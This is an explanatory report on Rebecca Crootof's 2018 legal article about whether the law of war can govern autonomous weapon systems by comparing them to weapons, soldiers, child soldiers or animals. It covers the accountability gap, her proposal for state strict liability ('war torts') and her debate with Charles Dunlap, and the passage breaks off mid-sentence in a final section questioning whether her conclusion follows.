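# Rebecca Crootof's "limits of analogy" argument about autonomous weapons

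## The law and the debate before 2018

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) is an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale Law School, about weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Crootof asks whether law written for ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers or animals can govern autonomous weapons. She finds that each comparison misleads or leaves legal questions unanswered, and concludes that states need to add new rules to existing law.

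The existing rules belong to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. Part of it comes from treaties, which bind only the states that join them. The rest is customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law, and which binds almost everyone. This difference matters for the United States, which fields some of the weapons in question. It has not joined the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that contains many of the rules below, but customary law still binds it to most of them.

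### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Crootof took her definition from her 2015 article *The Killer Robots Are Here*. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can independently select and engage targets, based on conclusions it draws from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints. "Engaging" a target usually means attacking it with force, but the definition also covers malicious software.

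Crootof places autonomous weapon systems at the end of a four-category scale. An inert weapon, such as a handheld firearm, does nothing unless a person is operating it. An automated weapon can go off long after its owners have left, but it only reacts to a trigger. A landmine, for example, explodes when anyone steps on it. A semi-autonomous weapon does part of the selecting or attacking by itself and needs a person for the rest. Most military drones of the time were semi-autonomous, because a human operator had to pick the target or approve the shot. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without a person doing either of these things.

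Crootof's standard example of the last category is the Phalanx, a gun that sits on warships as a final defence against incoming missiles and low-flying aircraft. It tracks an object, checks whether it is approaching, could manoeuvre to hit the ship and is moving within a set range of speeds, and fires if it meets these criteria. The Aegis combat system, which can control the gun, has several modes. In one, the crew decides on any use of lethal force. In "casualty" mode, the software treats the crew as out of action and defends the ship without them. Crootof classifies the system as autonomous because that mode exists, even if no captain ever switches it on. She compares it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which is still an autonomous robot even if its owner only ever points it at one stain.

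The boundaries on the scale are less clear than the examples suggest. A landmine that processed its sensor data to tell a child from a tank would count as autonomous, and Crootof concedes that critics could call the line between reacting and drawing conclusions arbitrary. Human approval raises a similar difficulty. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, requests an operator's permission to fire, but the operator has only seconds to give it. Crootof answers that a person's approval counts only if the person has enough time to judge the target, its military importance and the likely incidental harm. How much time is enough depends on the situation and is open to dispute.

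The US Department of Defense adopted a definition in 2012 that is close to Crootof's. In 2011, Britain's Ministry of Defence had reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with a human level of situational understanding, so a British policy against autonomous weapons ruled out almost no weapon that anyone could build. States still had not agreed on a definition in 2018.

These weapons are legally awkward because they can surprise the people who deploy them even when no part has broken. Crootof gives several reasons, beginning with interactions within complex programs that their designers did not foresee. Operators also misread what a system is doing, and the system may give no sign that anything is wrong. Nobody can test in advance how it will behave when it meets an enemy's autonomous system. If it relies on a neural network, software that learns its own rules from data, it may be impossible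 to find out afterwards why it acted unexpectedly. The sudden "flash crashes" in automated stock trading are a civilian parallel.

Most systems in service in 2018 behaved predictably because militaries ran them in semi-autonomous modes or in places where little changes. South Korea's SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot, watches the demilitarized zone on the border with the North, and the government maintains that it works only alongside a human operator. Because that predictability depended partly on the setting, it would be lost in a busy town.

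### Rules for weapons and rules for fighters

The law of weapons determines which weapons a state may field at all, based on their design and capabilities. Its oldest general rule dates to the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which European powers renounced arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". The modern version prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose. This rule protects combatants, while other rules protect civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, note that it concerns a weapon's effect on the person it hits, not how the weapon was aimed. Autonomy alone therefore cannot breach the rule, though an autonomous system carrying a prohibited munition would.

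A second general ban covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can direct them at a military objective or control their effects. The ban does not cover every inaccurate weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, give the example of the inaccurate SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Launching them towards cities was unlawful, but the missile itself was not, because Iraq could lawfully have used it against troops in open desert. The standard has also become stricter as technology has improved, and many of the bombs that aircraft dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today.

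Customary law probably also bans weapons that cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. States have outlawed particular weapons by treaty, with mixed results. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has no recorded violations, according to Crootof. The ban on chemical weapons has become customary law. An early ban on aerial bombardment did not outlast the invention of the aeroplane, and a ban on crossbows failed at once.

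Before fielding a new weapon, states conduct a legal review to check that it can be used lawfully. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that have joined the protocol to do this. Crootof holds that customary international law requires other states to conduct some form of review too, since a state cannot respect bans on weapons without examining the weapons it buys.

A fighter who kills a prisoner with a rifle that passes all these tests still violates the law of combatants, the rules on how fighters must behave. Three of its requirements govern attacks. One of them, distinction, requires the parties to direct attacks only at enemy combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. They may not target other civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

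Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule sets no numerical ratio between harm and advantage. In the Galić judgment of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked to what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, so the test does not depend on the attack's actual results.

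The third requirement is to take feasible precautions. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one likely to endanger civilians least.

International humanitarian law is written on the assumption that some soldiers will disobey it. The 1949 Geneva Conventions therefore require states to train their forces in the rules and to search for and try anyone suspected of a "grave breach", the Conventions' term for the most serious violations. Training and the threat of punishment are the law's two ways of trying to influence people who make their own decisions.

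### Who answers for a violation

An attack can kill many civilians without anyone having committed a war crime. Criminal liability requires that a person acted "willfully", and the authorities differ somewhat on what that covers. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, refers to intent and knowledge, including awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness as sufficient in its Blaškić judgment of 2000. Crootof uses the wider reading.

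An officer who sends an autonomous weapon system into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot tell shoppers from fighters, commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. But if a system with a good record unexpectedly destroys a hospital, and nobody intended this or consciously ran the risk, nobody is guilty. Lawyers use the term "accountability gap" for cases like this, where the event looks like a war crime but no person had the state of mind that the crime requires.

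Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for a subordinate's crimes if she has effective control over the subordinate, knows or has reason to know of the actual or intended crimes, and fails to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine includes punishment because no commander can prevent every crime. It also presupposes a crime by someone else, so it is unclear whether it applies when the subordinate cannot commit one.

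State responsibility is separate from individual guilt. A state is liable under international law for wrongful acts attributable to it, including those of its armed forces. It must make reparation, but its liability carries no criminal punishment. Liability still requires a wrongful act, and it is not obvious that an unforeseeable accident is one. Crootof had proposed in "War Torts" (2016) that states should be strictly liable for harm from their autonomous weapon systems, so that they would pay regardless of fault.

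### The dispute over a ban

When the paper appeared, the debate over autonomous weapons had been running for more than five years. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively and released a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It argued that such weapons would be unable to follow the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. They might also contravene the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". It added that machines lack the human qualities that restrain killing even where the law does not, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter.

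Governments took this up quickly. As Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in April 2013, and a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, then called for national moratoria on the weapons. That November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms. The experts met in Geneva in May 2014.

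The most influential legal reply to Human Rights Watch was Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). Schmitt accused the organization of confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether somebody has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against enemy troops, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that is used unlawfully when someone shoots a civilian with it. He argued that autonomous weapon systems need case-by-case judgement on both questions, and that if they were as incapable as Human Rights Watch believed, customary law would already prohibit them and no new ban would be necessary. He also thought a ban premature because it might rule out weapons that would spare civilians.

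A few months later, Schmitt and Thurnher went further, arguing that even a system completely unable to tell a civilian from a combatant has lawful uses. They reasoned that some battlefields contain no civilians, such as those where the targets are a tank formation in remote desert or warships on the high seas far from shipping routes.

As an answer to the claim that all such weapons are inherently unlawful, this seems to me to be correct, and Crootof accepts it.

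It is a weaker answer to Human Rights Watch's worry about towns, because there everything depends on commanders keeping the machine within conditions it can handle. Schmitt was confident that they would. He expected these systems to attack only targets that met set criteria, inside areas that people had chosen, and he dismissed the idea of robots "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention. He compared a malfunctioning system to a missile that loses guidance. Crootof's 2018 account of unpredictability differs from his because she thinks that autonomy adds new kinds of failure to the familiar ones.

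In 2015 Crootof's position was closer to Schmitt's. Both camps had assumed that autonomous weapons lay in the future, and Schmitt wrote that none had "even left the drawing board". Crootof replied that, on a sensible definition, armed forces already had them. She argued that the weapons could not be unlawful as a class, since states were using them lawfully and with little criticism, and that states were unlikely to give them up. She listed eight qualities that seem to help a weapons ban succeed, such as the weapon being ineffective or other means being able to do the same job. She found that only one of the eight, the engagement of civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

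Much of this depends on how "autonomous" is defined. If the Phalanx counts as autonomous and is lawful, then autonomy by itself does not make a weapon unlawful. But Human Rights Watch had classed defences of that kind as "automatic" and had not proposed to ban them. The lawfulness of a gun that shoots down missiles at sea is also poor evidence that a machine that picks out fighters in a street would be lawful. Crootof objected that the "automatic" label depended on whether a machine works in a structured environment, so the same weapon could change category if it were moved.

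Rather than treating existing law as enough, Crootof's 2015 article ends by calling for deliberate international regulation of autonomous weapon systems. She wanted it soon, by treaty or less formal means, and thought it could secure many of the protections people hoped to get from a ban. The article left open what those rules should be modeled on. The debate offered little guidance, because both supporters and opponents of a ban treated the systems as weapons in some arguments and as soldiers in others.

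## The four comparisons tested in the 2018 paper

In Crootof's central example, the same autonomous weapon system on the same battlefield can comply with the rule of distinction or violate it, depending on what one compares it to. If one compares it to a weapon, the test is whether a person can use it against lawful targets only. A commander can do that by choosing the right place and time, so the system passes. If one compares it to a combatant, the system itself must distinguish fighters from civilians, and active fighters from wounded ones. No system could reliably do this in 2018, so on this view deploying one was unlawful.

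The second result holds only for current technology. The roboticist Ronald Arkin predicted in 2012 that robots might meet the distinction rule in as little as ten years, while another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, believed they never would. If Arkin were right, a system could pass under both comparisons, and this conflict would disappear.

The combatant reading is also the weaker of the two as a matter of law. The duty to distinguish falls on the parties to a conflict, and a machine is not a party. Crootof notes that the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* takes the same view of proportionality, which it applies to persons and not to weapons. A defender of existing law could therefore argue that all that matters is whether the commander distinguished. That argument works well for a gun defending a ship, but less well for a machine sent into a town to look for fighters, because someone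 or something has to tell them from the shopkeepers and the commander is not there to do it.

Both supporters and opponents of a ban compare autonomous weapons sometimes to soldiers and sometimes to other weapons. Supporters treat them as soldiers when they argue that robots could not follow the law of targeting, would show no mercy and could not be held responsible for war crimes. They treat them as weapons when they cite the treaty on blinding lasers to show that states can ban a weapon pre-emptively. Opponents treat them as weapons when they argue that a commander can use them lawfully, and perhaps more precisely than older arms, but as soldiers when they add that a robot will not get tired or take revenge.

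Crootof admits in a footnote that she had done this too. The passage she cites, from Crootof (2015), lists reasons states want these weapons. It starts with political motives, such as keeping soldiers out of danger, then gives the advantages of better equipment: one operator can monitor more machines, and a system that needs no constant radio link is harder to jam. It then describes the systems as if they were soldiers, saying that they do not get hungry, bored or sick, that they do dirty work without complaint, and that they do not act "for vengeance or vainglory". In *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, an earlier synopsis of her argument in Just Security, she attributes such inconsistencies to the poor fit of both comparisons, not to bad faith.

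Some switching between analogies is legitimate. A self-driving truck can be a "vehicle" under a speed limit and a "driver" when a court decides who is liable for a crash, and Crootof asks only that people give a reason for each choice. By that standard, both camps have a better defence than she allows them. Someone who says that a robot never gets tired is comparing its performance with a soldier's, and can do so without applying the law of combatants to it. A supporter of a ban can consistently argue that states should prohibit a weapon because it would do a soldier's job badly. Switching becomes a fault when someone uses it to escape both sets of rules, as when they argue that the machine need not distinguish civilians from combatants because it is a weapon, and that nobody need supervise it because it distinguishes them better than a soldier does.

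### Weapons

The autonomous systems in service in 2018 met the general tests for a lawful weapon, which Crootof calls a "low bar". She describes four problems that remain after a system passes these tests.

One open question is how much legal review an autonomous weapon needs. A rifle works in much the same way wherever a soldier fires it, but an autonomous system's behaviour depends partly on what its sensors pick up. Reviewers therefore have to test it in many simulated and real settings and clear it only for similar ones. This is fairly easy for a system used only in outer space, where little varies, but much harder for a ground vehicle that might go to a desert one month and a city the next. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended simulating thousands of cases, measuring performance statistically, and then checking the simulation's predictions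 in the real world, including in extreme cases. But no international rule sets a standard, and Crootof sees a risk that states will interpret general principles in their own ways and field unlawful weapons.

In-field learning, a system's ability to change its behaviour after deployment in response to what it encounters, makes review even harder. The review process is designed for weapons that engineers alter and lawyers then examine before anyone fields the new version. A system that learns after deployment can come to differ significantly from the version the lawyers approved, and Crootof found no precedent for evaluating it. She suggests short deployments, regular evaluations and resets, or a ban on learning in the functions that select and attack targets. Each of these measures would probably require new national guidelines, if not international standards.

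These two problems probably don't count against the comparison itself. An autonomous weapon system is subject to review because it is a weapon, and Crootof later said on the podcast Tech Refactored that the comparison is useful for this purpose. The problem is the lack of a review method. Reviews of ordinary arms were already weak because most states did not publicly acknowledge conducting them, and a government could avoid one by presenting a new weapon as a minor modification of an old one. Crootof saw a benefit in the debate over autonomy, which had led six states, including Russia and the United States, to outline their review procedures.

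The third problem Crootof raises is criminal liability. In the earlier example, a system with a good record unexpectedly destroys a hospital. If the system counts as a weapon, the commander who deployed it is not guilty, because he neither intended the harm nor consciously ran the risk, and the law treats the attack as an accident. The state may choose to compensate the victims, but otherwise, in her words, "the harm will lie where it falls". Human Rights Watch, among others, has argued that this could encourage commanders to use the systems where they should not.

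The victims would be no better off if an ordinary missile had lost guidance and hit the same hospital. Crootof says on Tech Refactored that the accountability gap exists regardless of the type of weapon, because the law of war has no system of accountability for accidents. Autonomy makes this existing gap more obvious, and a better comparison would not close it.

The last problem is the distance, in time and space, between a human decision and its effect. One example, from Crootof's earlier article, is Israel's Harpy, an aircraft-like weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. Whoever launches it knows that it will attack radars that match its programmed parameters, but not which ones. Landmines, fire-and-forget missiles and armed drones had already weakened the link between the person and the target, and critics had objected to them for that reason. Autonomous systems can weaken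 it further. The law of weapons helps little here because it deals with a weapon's design and capabilities, and Crootof found it unclear whether customary law requires any particular level of human involvement in an attack. This seems to be the most serious of the four problems, because the further commanders are from the target, the more the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the machine can tell apart, an ability that is easy to overlook when the system is compared to a weapon.

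### Combatants

States don't conduct Article 36 reviews of soldiers, so the combatant comparison replaces the question of how to review a learning system with one about training. Courses in international humanitarian law assume that students have common sense, can apply a general rule to a new situation, and learned basic morality by growing up in a society. A machine has only its code and its training data. Crootof points out that data sets are often biased and algorithms are inflexible. AI systems have also behaved in surprising ways because their programmers wrongly assumed they would stay within some obvious, unstated limit.

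Researchers had proposed two substitutes for a soldier's training. Arkin suggested a supervising program that would prevent the weapon from firing unless the attack complied with the law and the rules of engagement. Crootof replies that this assumes someone can write a decision tree in advance for every contingency. Others wanted to build machines that learn moral behaviour from experience. Both approaches require the machine to recognize what is in front of it at least as well as a human soldier would, because it cannot follow a rule against shooting people who surrender if it cannot recognize a surrender.

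The law's other way of influencing soldiers is the threat of punishment, but a machine will not hold fire for fear of prison as a soldier might. Crootof adds that no existing system could commit a war crime, because none could act intentionally or recklessly.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had already considered how one might punish a robot. A court could dock its wages, if it earned any, or confine or destroy it for worse offences. Sparrow argued that none of this would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. He doubted that machines would ever reach that point. If they did, he argued, there would be no point in building them, because people would have to care as much about the robots' deaths as about those of the soldiers they had replaced.

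In the hospital case, the machine resembles a rogue soldier, except that no court can convict it. The person who deployed it would be directly liable only for ordering or directly contributing to the unlawful attack, and nobody did either, which leaves command responsibility. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, had suggested in 2013 that states might need to amend that doctrine to cover autonomous weapons, and the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin had proposed a graduated scheme of criminal liability for commanders.

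Crootof rejects making whoever is nominally in control liable in every case, because this would bring a criminal negligence standard into international criminal law. She considers that standard incompatible with the principle of no punishment without guilt. She also thinks it would misuse the doctrine of command responsibility, which requires superiors to punish the crimes they could not prevent. A commander can neither predict the machine's failure nor punish the machine, so he has no way to meet that duty.

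This is a strong argument against holding commanders responsible for everything their machines do. It is weaker against prosecuting a commander who ignored warning signs, because existing doctrine covers superiors who merely had reason to know of their subordinates' crimes. There were no warning signs in the hospital case, so the commander would go free.

### Child soldiers

Crootof considers child soldiers and animals because both can act unpredictably and can do what looks like a war crime without the required state of mind. There is at least a substantial body of law on child soldiers. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to enlist children under fifteen or use them in hostilities. A 2000 protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child raised the minimum age for direct participation in fighting to eighteen.

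The law is less settled on whether the children themselves can be guilty. The Geneva Conventions set no age of criminal responsibility. The International Criminal Court cannot try people for what they did before they turned eighteen, but it leaves such cases to states, whose minimum ages range from seven to sixteen.

If a child soldier had destroyed the hospital, the commander would be guilty of using a child soldier, which is a crime regardless of what the child does. Crootof argues that he should also be liable for what the child did, so this comparison leaves no accountability gap. But it depends on a ban meant to protect children from combat, forced labour and sexual exploitation, and machines need no such protection. On Tech Refactored, she remarked that even the most enthusiastic member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots would not call for a ban to protect the robots.

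Supporters of a ban might still find the comparison useful. If using a certain kind of fighter is a crime, a commander commits it by deploying one, and a court does not need to ask whether anyone foresaw what happened next. The same rule would work for machines, whatever the reason for banning them. Crootof answers that states are unlikely to ban autonomous weapon systems. She may well be right, but that political forecast doesn't show that the comparison is flawed.

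Sparrow had used child soldiers for a different purpose, to understand moral responsibility. He argued that children are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them, yet do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He expected future military robots to be in the same position. Either nobody would be held responsible for the people they killed, or an officer would be blamed for something he could not control, so Sparrow concluded that using them would be unethical. In a note, he acknowledged that this problem of responsibility is far from the main thing wrong with sending children to war. The ban on child soldiers exists to protect children, but that does not affect his argument, because he took no legal rule from the comparison.

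Sparrow's robots are also more advanced than Crootof's definition requires. In his main example, an aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers it knows are surrendering, and it has reasons for doing so. Sparrow thought a merely unpredictable weapon would be closer to long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of stray shells and remains responsible for the people they kill. The hospital case looks more like artillery than like the aircraft. If so, the commander may bear some moral responsibility for the hospital even though he has committed no crime.

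### Animals

Crootof considers animals in many ways the best comparison. Armies have used elephants, dogs, dolphins and bees. A war dog is not quite a weapon, because it can act on its own and surprise its handler, or a soldier, because nobody can teach it the law or convict it of a crime. Armies manage these animals by training them extensively and giving them limited tasks, which is close to how they manage autonomous systems.

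Her best-known illustration is the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War. Trainers taught them to run under tanks with explosives on their backs. A lever on the pack caught on the hull and set off the charge, killing the dog. According to the story, the trainers had used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs followed the familiar smell and ran under Soviet tanks. On Tech Refactored, Crootof drew the lesson that autonomous systems, too, will do what they were trained to do and cannot be expected to know what the training was for.

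The story about the smell of diesel may not be true. *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014), a post on the tank-history blog Tank Archives, translates a Soviet engineer's July 1941 report on trials held in 1939 and 1940. In one trial a dog destroyed a moving MS-1, an obsolete tank with a petrol engine. The blogger infers that the army trained its dogs on old petrol tanks and that the story is a rumour. But the engineer names only that one tank and does not describe the dogs' usual training, so the report casts doubt on the story without disproving it. Crootof's point about training does not depend on the smell. By other accounts, the first dogs at the front had practised on stationary tanks that were not firing, and several of them fled from the gunfire and blew up in Soviet trenches.

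The comparison to animals provides almost no law for autonomous weapons. Animals have no status as combatants, and Crootof found only one reference to animals in armed conflict in all the treaties of international humanitarian law, a ban on attaching booby-traps to animals or their carcasses. Under a traditional principle, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, so they are largely free to use animals in war. Older courts did try animals themselves, with more than two hundred well-recorded trials in Western Europe from the ninth to the nineteenth century, and one dog went to prison for a year.

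Crootof's own version of the hospital case is a war dog that mistakenly carries its explosives under an ambulance or a school bus. She finds it unclear whether anyone would be responsible, though she cites the legal scholar Karsten Nowrot, who suggests that the human handler would be. Applied to the hospital, his view suggests that the system's operator would be responsible. But a war crime would presumably still require intent or recklessness on the operator's part, so the same gap would remain. Other areas of law offer more useful rules. As the podcast's host pointed out, someone who keeps a tiger is more likely to be liable for the injuries it causes than someone who keeps a dog. Crootof's proposal to make states strictly liable relies on similar rules for unusually dangerous activities.

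She also argues that all four comparisons misjudge how independent an autonomous weapon system is. Calling it a weapon understates its independence, while the other three overstate it, because the people who deploy a system can restrict it to a semi-autonomous mode or rewrite its code, and an enemy who hacks it may gain complete control. Someone can trick or coerce a soldier, a child or a dog, but cannot reprogram them.

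| Comparison | Trait shared | Trait misstated | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | People deploy it and can use it against lawful targets only | Independence understated | How to review a system that learns, and how closely people must be involved in attacks |
| Combatant | Selects and attacks targets | Independence overstated; common sense and fear of punishment assumed | How to train it, and who answers for unforeseen harm |
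| Child soldier | Acts unpredictably, without criminal intent | Independence overstated; need for protection assumed | Who is liable if using the system is not itself a crime |
| Animal | Acts unpredictably, without criminal intent; responds to training | Independence overstated | Which rules apply at all, and whether the handler is liable |

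## From failed analogies to new law

Crootof uses the four comparisons to support a more general argument about when a new technology calls for new law. In outline, it runs:

1. Lawyers can stretch an existing rule to cover a new thing only if the new thing shares the legally salient traits of the old one, meaning the features that matter to how the rule applies.
2. All four comparisons misstate a trait of this kind, so they mislead.
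3. They also constrain people's ideas about what autonomous weapon systems could become.
4. Existing law therefore cannot answer some questions about these systems, and states need supplemental law: new rules that fill the gaps and leave the rest of international humanitarian law in place.

The weapon comparison understates the independence of autonomous weapons, and the other three comparisons overstate it. People can limit a machine's independence, but its abilities can also grow in ways that no recruit's can. Crootof notes that a system can learn from millions of simulated experiences, download what other systems have learned, and receive new hardware. She used the term "autonomous weapon system" to be consistent with other writers, but thought "autonomous agent" might be better because the word "weapon" already suggests one of the comparisons.

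Crootof uses the phrase "driverless car" to show how an analogy can limit the way people think about a technology. The phrase brings to mind a privately owned car with nobody at the wheel, although an autonomous vehicle needs no steering wheel and could be one node on a "smart highway" or a service that people lease. Comparing an autonomous weapon system to a weapon, a soldier, a child or a dog likewise suggests that it has a single body, which it may not. The US Navy's LOCUST system could already launch up to thirty small drones that kept formation by exchanging signals. Crootof imagines a far larger network of sensors, vehicles and central "brains". Each part might easily pass a legal review, or not count as an autonomous weapon at all, even though the whole would be a new means of waging war.

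A system might also be a team of people and machines. The program ALPHA beat a retired US Air Force colonel in flight simulators, but its designers meant it to advise human pilots or fly alongside them. Or a system might be malware, which has no body and can copy itself. Stuxnet, a program with a good deal of autonomy, destroyed 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and experts disagreed about whether this was an "armed attack" that would justify force in response.

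These examples prove that the technology is varied, but not that analogies stop people from noticing that variety. Crootof names no negotiator or weapons reviewer who overlooked a swarm because he was thinking of a single robot, and her own definition covers networks and malware. Existing law can also cover them to some extent. Article 36 requires a review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a state could review the network as well as its parts.

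Crootof accepts that analogy has its uses and that most rules of international humanitarian law fit most new technologies most of the time. More than thirty states had air and missile defences with human-supervised autonomous modes, and she thought states could regulate most of the systems then in use by treating them as weapons. But she worried that "the analogy that works today will not necessarily work tomorrow". She expected trouble from systems that learn in the field and from autonomous cyber operations.

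### What Crootof asks for

Crootof wants states to revise old rules or write new ones where analogies fail. She asks for standards for training and legally reviewing increasingly independent systems, and for a way to hold someone accountable for accidents, which are certain to happen but can't be foreseen individually. She also wants a wider debate about how much human oversight, control or judgement targeting requires in all attacks, including those with ordinary weapons. These are agenda items more than rules, and the one worked-out proposal she points to, on accidents, comes from an article she published two years earlier.

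In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argued that lawyers should have asked what kind of liability suits autonomous weapons, instead of continuing to ask who could be guilty of a war crime. Criminal law punishes moral wrongs. Tort law lets injured people claim compensation in civil cases, including for harm caused by useful activities. It changed greatly when the machines of the Industrial Revolution began injuring strangers. Crootof proposed the term "war torts" for serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. The same act could be both a war crime and a war tort.

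Crootof would make states pay rather than individual officers, because states can afford to and because they decide which systems to buy and where to send them. Part of this needs no new law, since a state is already responsible for what its armed forces do, whether one compares the machine to a weapon or to a soldier.

The new part is strict liability, under which the state pays even if everyone took proper care. Crootof's main reasons for it come from domestic law. With complex products, victims can rarely prove who was careless or that the carelessness caused the injury, and an unpredictable autonomous system makes this nearly impossible. She also draws on the law about dangerous animals and "ultra-hazardous" activities, which remain risky even when people take the greatest care. Under a negligence rule, a state that met the standard of care could use the systems as often as it liked and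 pay nothing. Strict liability gives it a reason to use them less and to protect them better against hackers. A state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

Crootof cites the case of Iran Air Flight 655 as evidence that states might accept this. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By her account, the ship's Aegis system had labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorized it to fire despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but never admitted fault. Crootof infers that governments may object to moral blame more than to paying. The case only partly supports her, because the United States paid in a settlement, after contesting the jurisdiction of the International Court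 of Justice, and accepted no rule that would bind it in future cases.

Enforcement would be harder still. Crootof suggests a treaty, a special tribunal, and independent officials who would sue on behalf of victims. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that consent. In 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and four of the five permanent members of the Security Council did not. States had also negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few had entered into force. Crootof's reply is a reasonable guess about politics. She argues that after a massacre by an autonomous weapon the public would demand that someone answer for it, and that courts would probably stretch criminal law to find a culprit if states had provided no alternative.

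Strict liability also faces a doctrinal difficulty, because state responsibility requires a wrongful act and an unforeseeable accident may not be one. *War Torts* treats such accidents as serious violations. If they are not, strict liability would have to be a new rule rather than a clarification of an old one, which would strengthen the 2018 article's case for supplemental law.

In the earlier Just Security synopsis, Crootof proposed a separate treaty, a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters", to cover anything that takes part in armed conflict but is neither a traditional weapon nor a traditional combatant. She wanted states to negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because she thought it was misleading to discuss the technology alongside traditional weapons, and she admitted that the political and practical obstacles were significant. The 2018 article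 omits the proposal, probably wisely, because such a treaty could have grouped autonomous systems with child soldiers and war dogs, and she concludes that the reasons for regulating child soldiers do not carry over to machines.

### The debate with Charles Dunlap

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general who teaches law at Duke University, debated Crootof at Yale Law School in April 2018 on whether existing law is sufficient. In *Autonomous weapons and the law*, Dunlap (2018) argues that the best way to regulate any weapon is to insist on strict compliance with existing law. He says that rules for a specific technology capture it in a "snapshot" and can have unintended or even counterproductive effects as the science advances.

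Dunlap added a political reason at the Brookings Institution the same week. China had declined to clarify whether the international law on the use of force applied to cyber warfare, and the chief of the Russian general staff had spoken of immediately destroying an enemy's economy and state administration. Dunlap feared that too many governments would like to believe the law had a gap for autonomous weapons, and he did not want lawyers to tell them it did.

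The debate seems to have narrowed the dispute a good deal. According to Dunlap, Crootof wanted norms for testing and evaluating the systems, and for state responsibility when one causes unexpected harm, but it became apparent that she did not want to abandon existing law as a whole. On those terms he "found much agreement". His account is only one debater's, and it omits her call for a discussion of human control, but it fits the conclusion of her article, where she asks for new rules only where existing law is insufficient. In the abstract, she claims more broadly that all potential analogies "fail to address the legal issues raised by autonomous weapon systems". Someone who read only the abstract would expect her to demand much more.

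Dunlap and Crootof still disagreed about criminal liability. Dunlap would require whoever activates a system to understand it reasonably well and be able to anticipate that it will operate lawfully, and he thinks that someone who uses one unreasonably might be criminally liable. Crootof had warned in *War Torts* that if negligence were a crime in war, and commanders were liable for their subordinates' negligence, every commander would be a war criminal. They also defined autonomy differently. Dunlap classes the Phalanx gun as semi-autonomous, because people choose the groups of targets it may attack. He reserves "fully autonomous" for machine-learning weapons that he thought did not yet exist, so his confidence in existing law extends to weapons to which no one had yet applied it.

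Crootof and BJ Ard, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, later gave a fuller answer to the snapshot objection in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021). They compare a rule against AK-47s in a park with a rule against doing anything there that might hurt others. The general rule will outlast changes in technology, but the specific one is clearer and leaves less discretion to whoever interprets it. In war, the first interpreter is usually the state that wants to use the weapon, so the discretion that general rules leave is a serious drawback of Dunlap's approach. Lawmakers can also plan for change by giving a rule an expiry date, or by adding protocols to a framework treaty, as states have done with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

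### Whether the conclusion follows

Dunlap disputed the need for new law but did not dispute Crootof's reasoning from four failed analogies to that need. The objections to her reasoning below are this report's own analysis and do not come from a published critic.

The failure of four analogies does not prove that every analogy fails. Crootof never shows that her list is complete, and one of her footnotes contains another candidate, the corporation. There she cites Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar who argued that courts could convict and punish robots much as they do people and corporations. A corporation acts through many bodies at once, has no mind of its own, and follows policies that its directors can rewrite, so this analogy avoids several of the faults she finds in the others. She does not test it, and it might still fail, not least because the International Criminal Court tries only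 natural persons.

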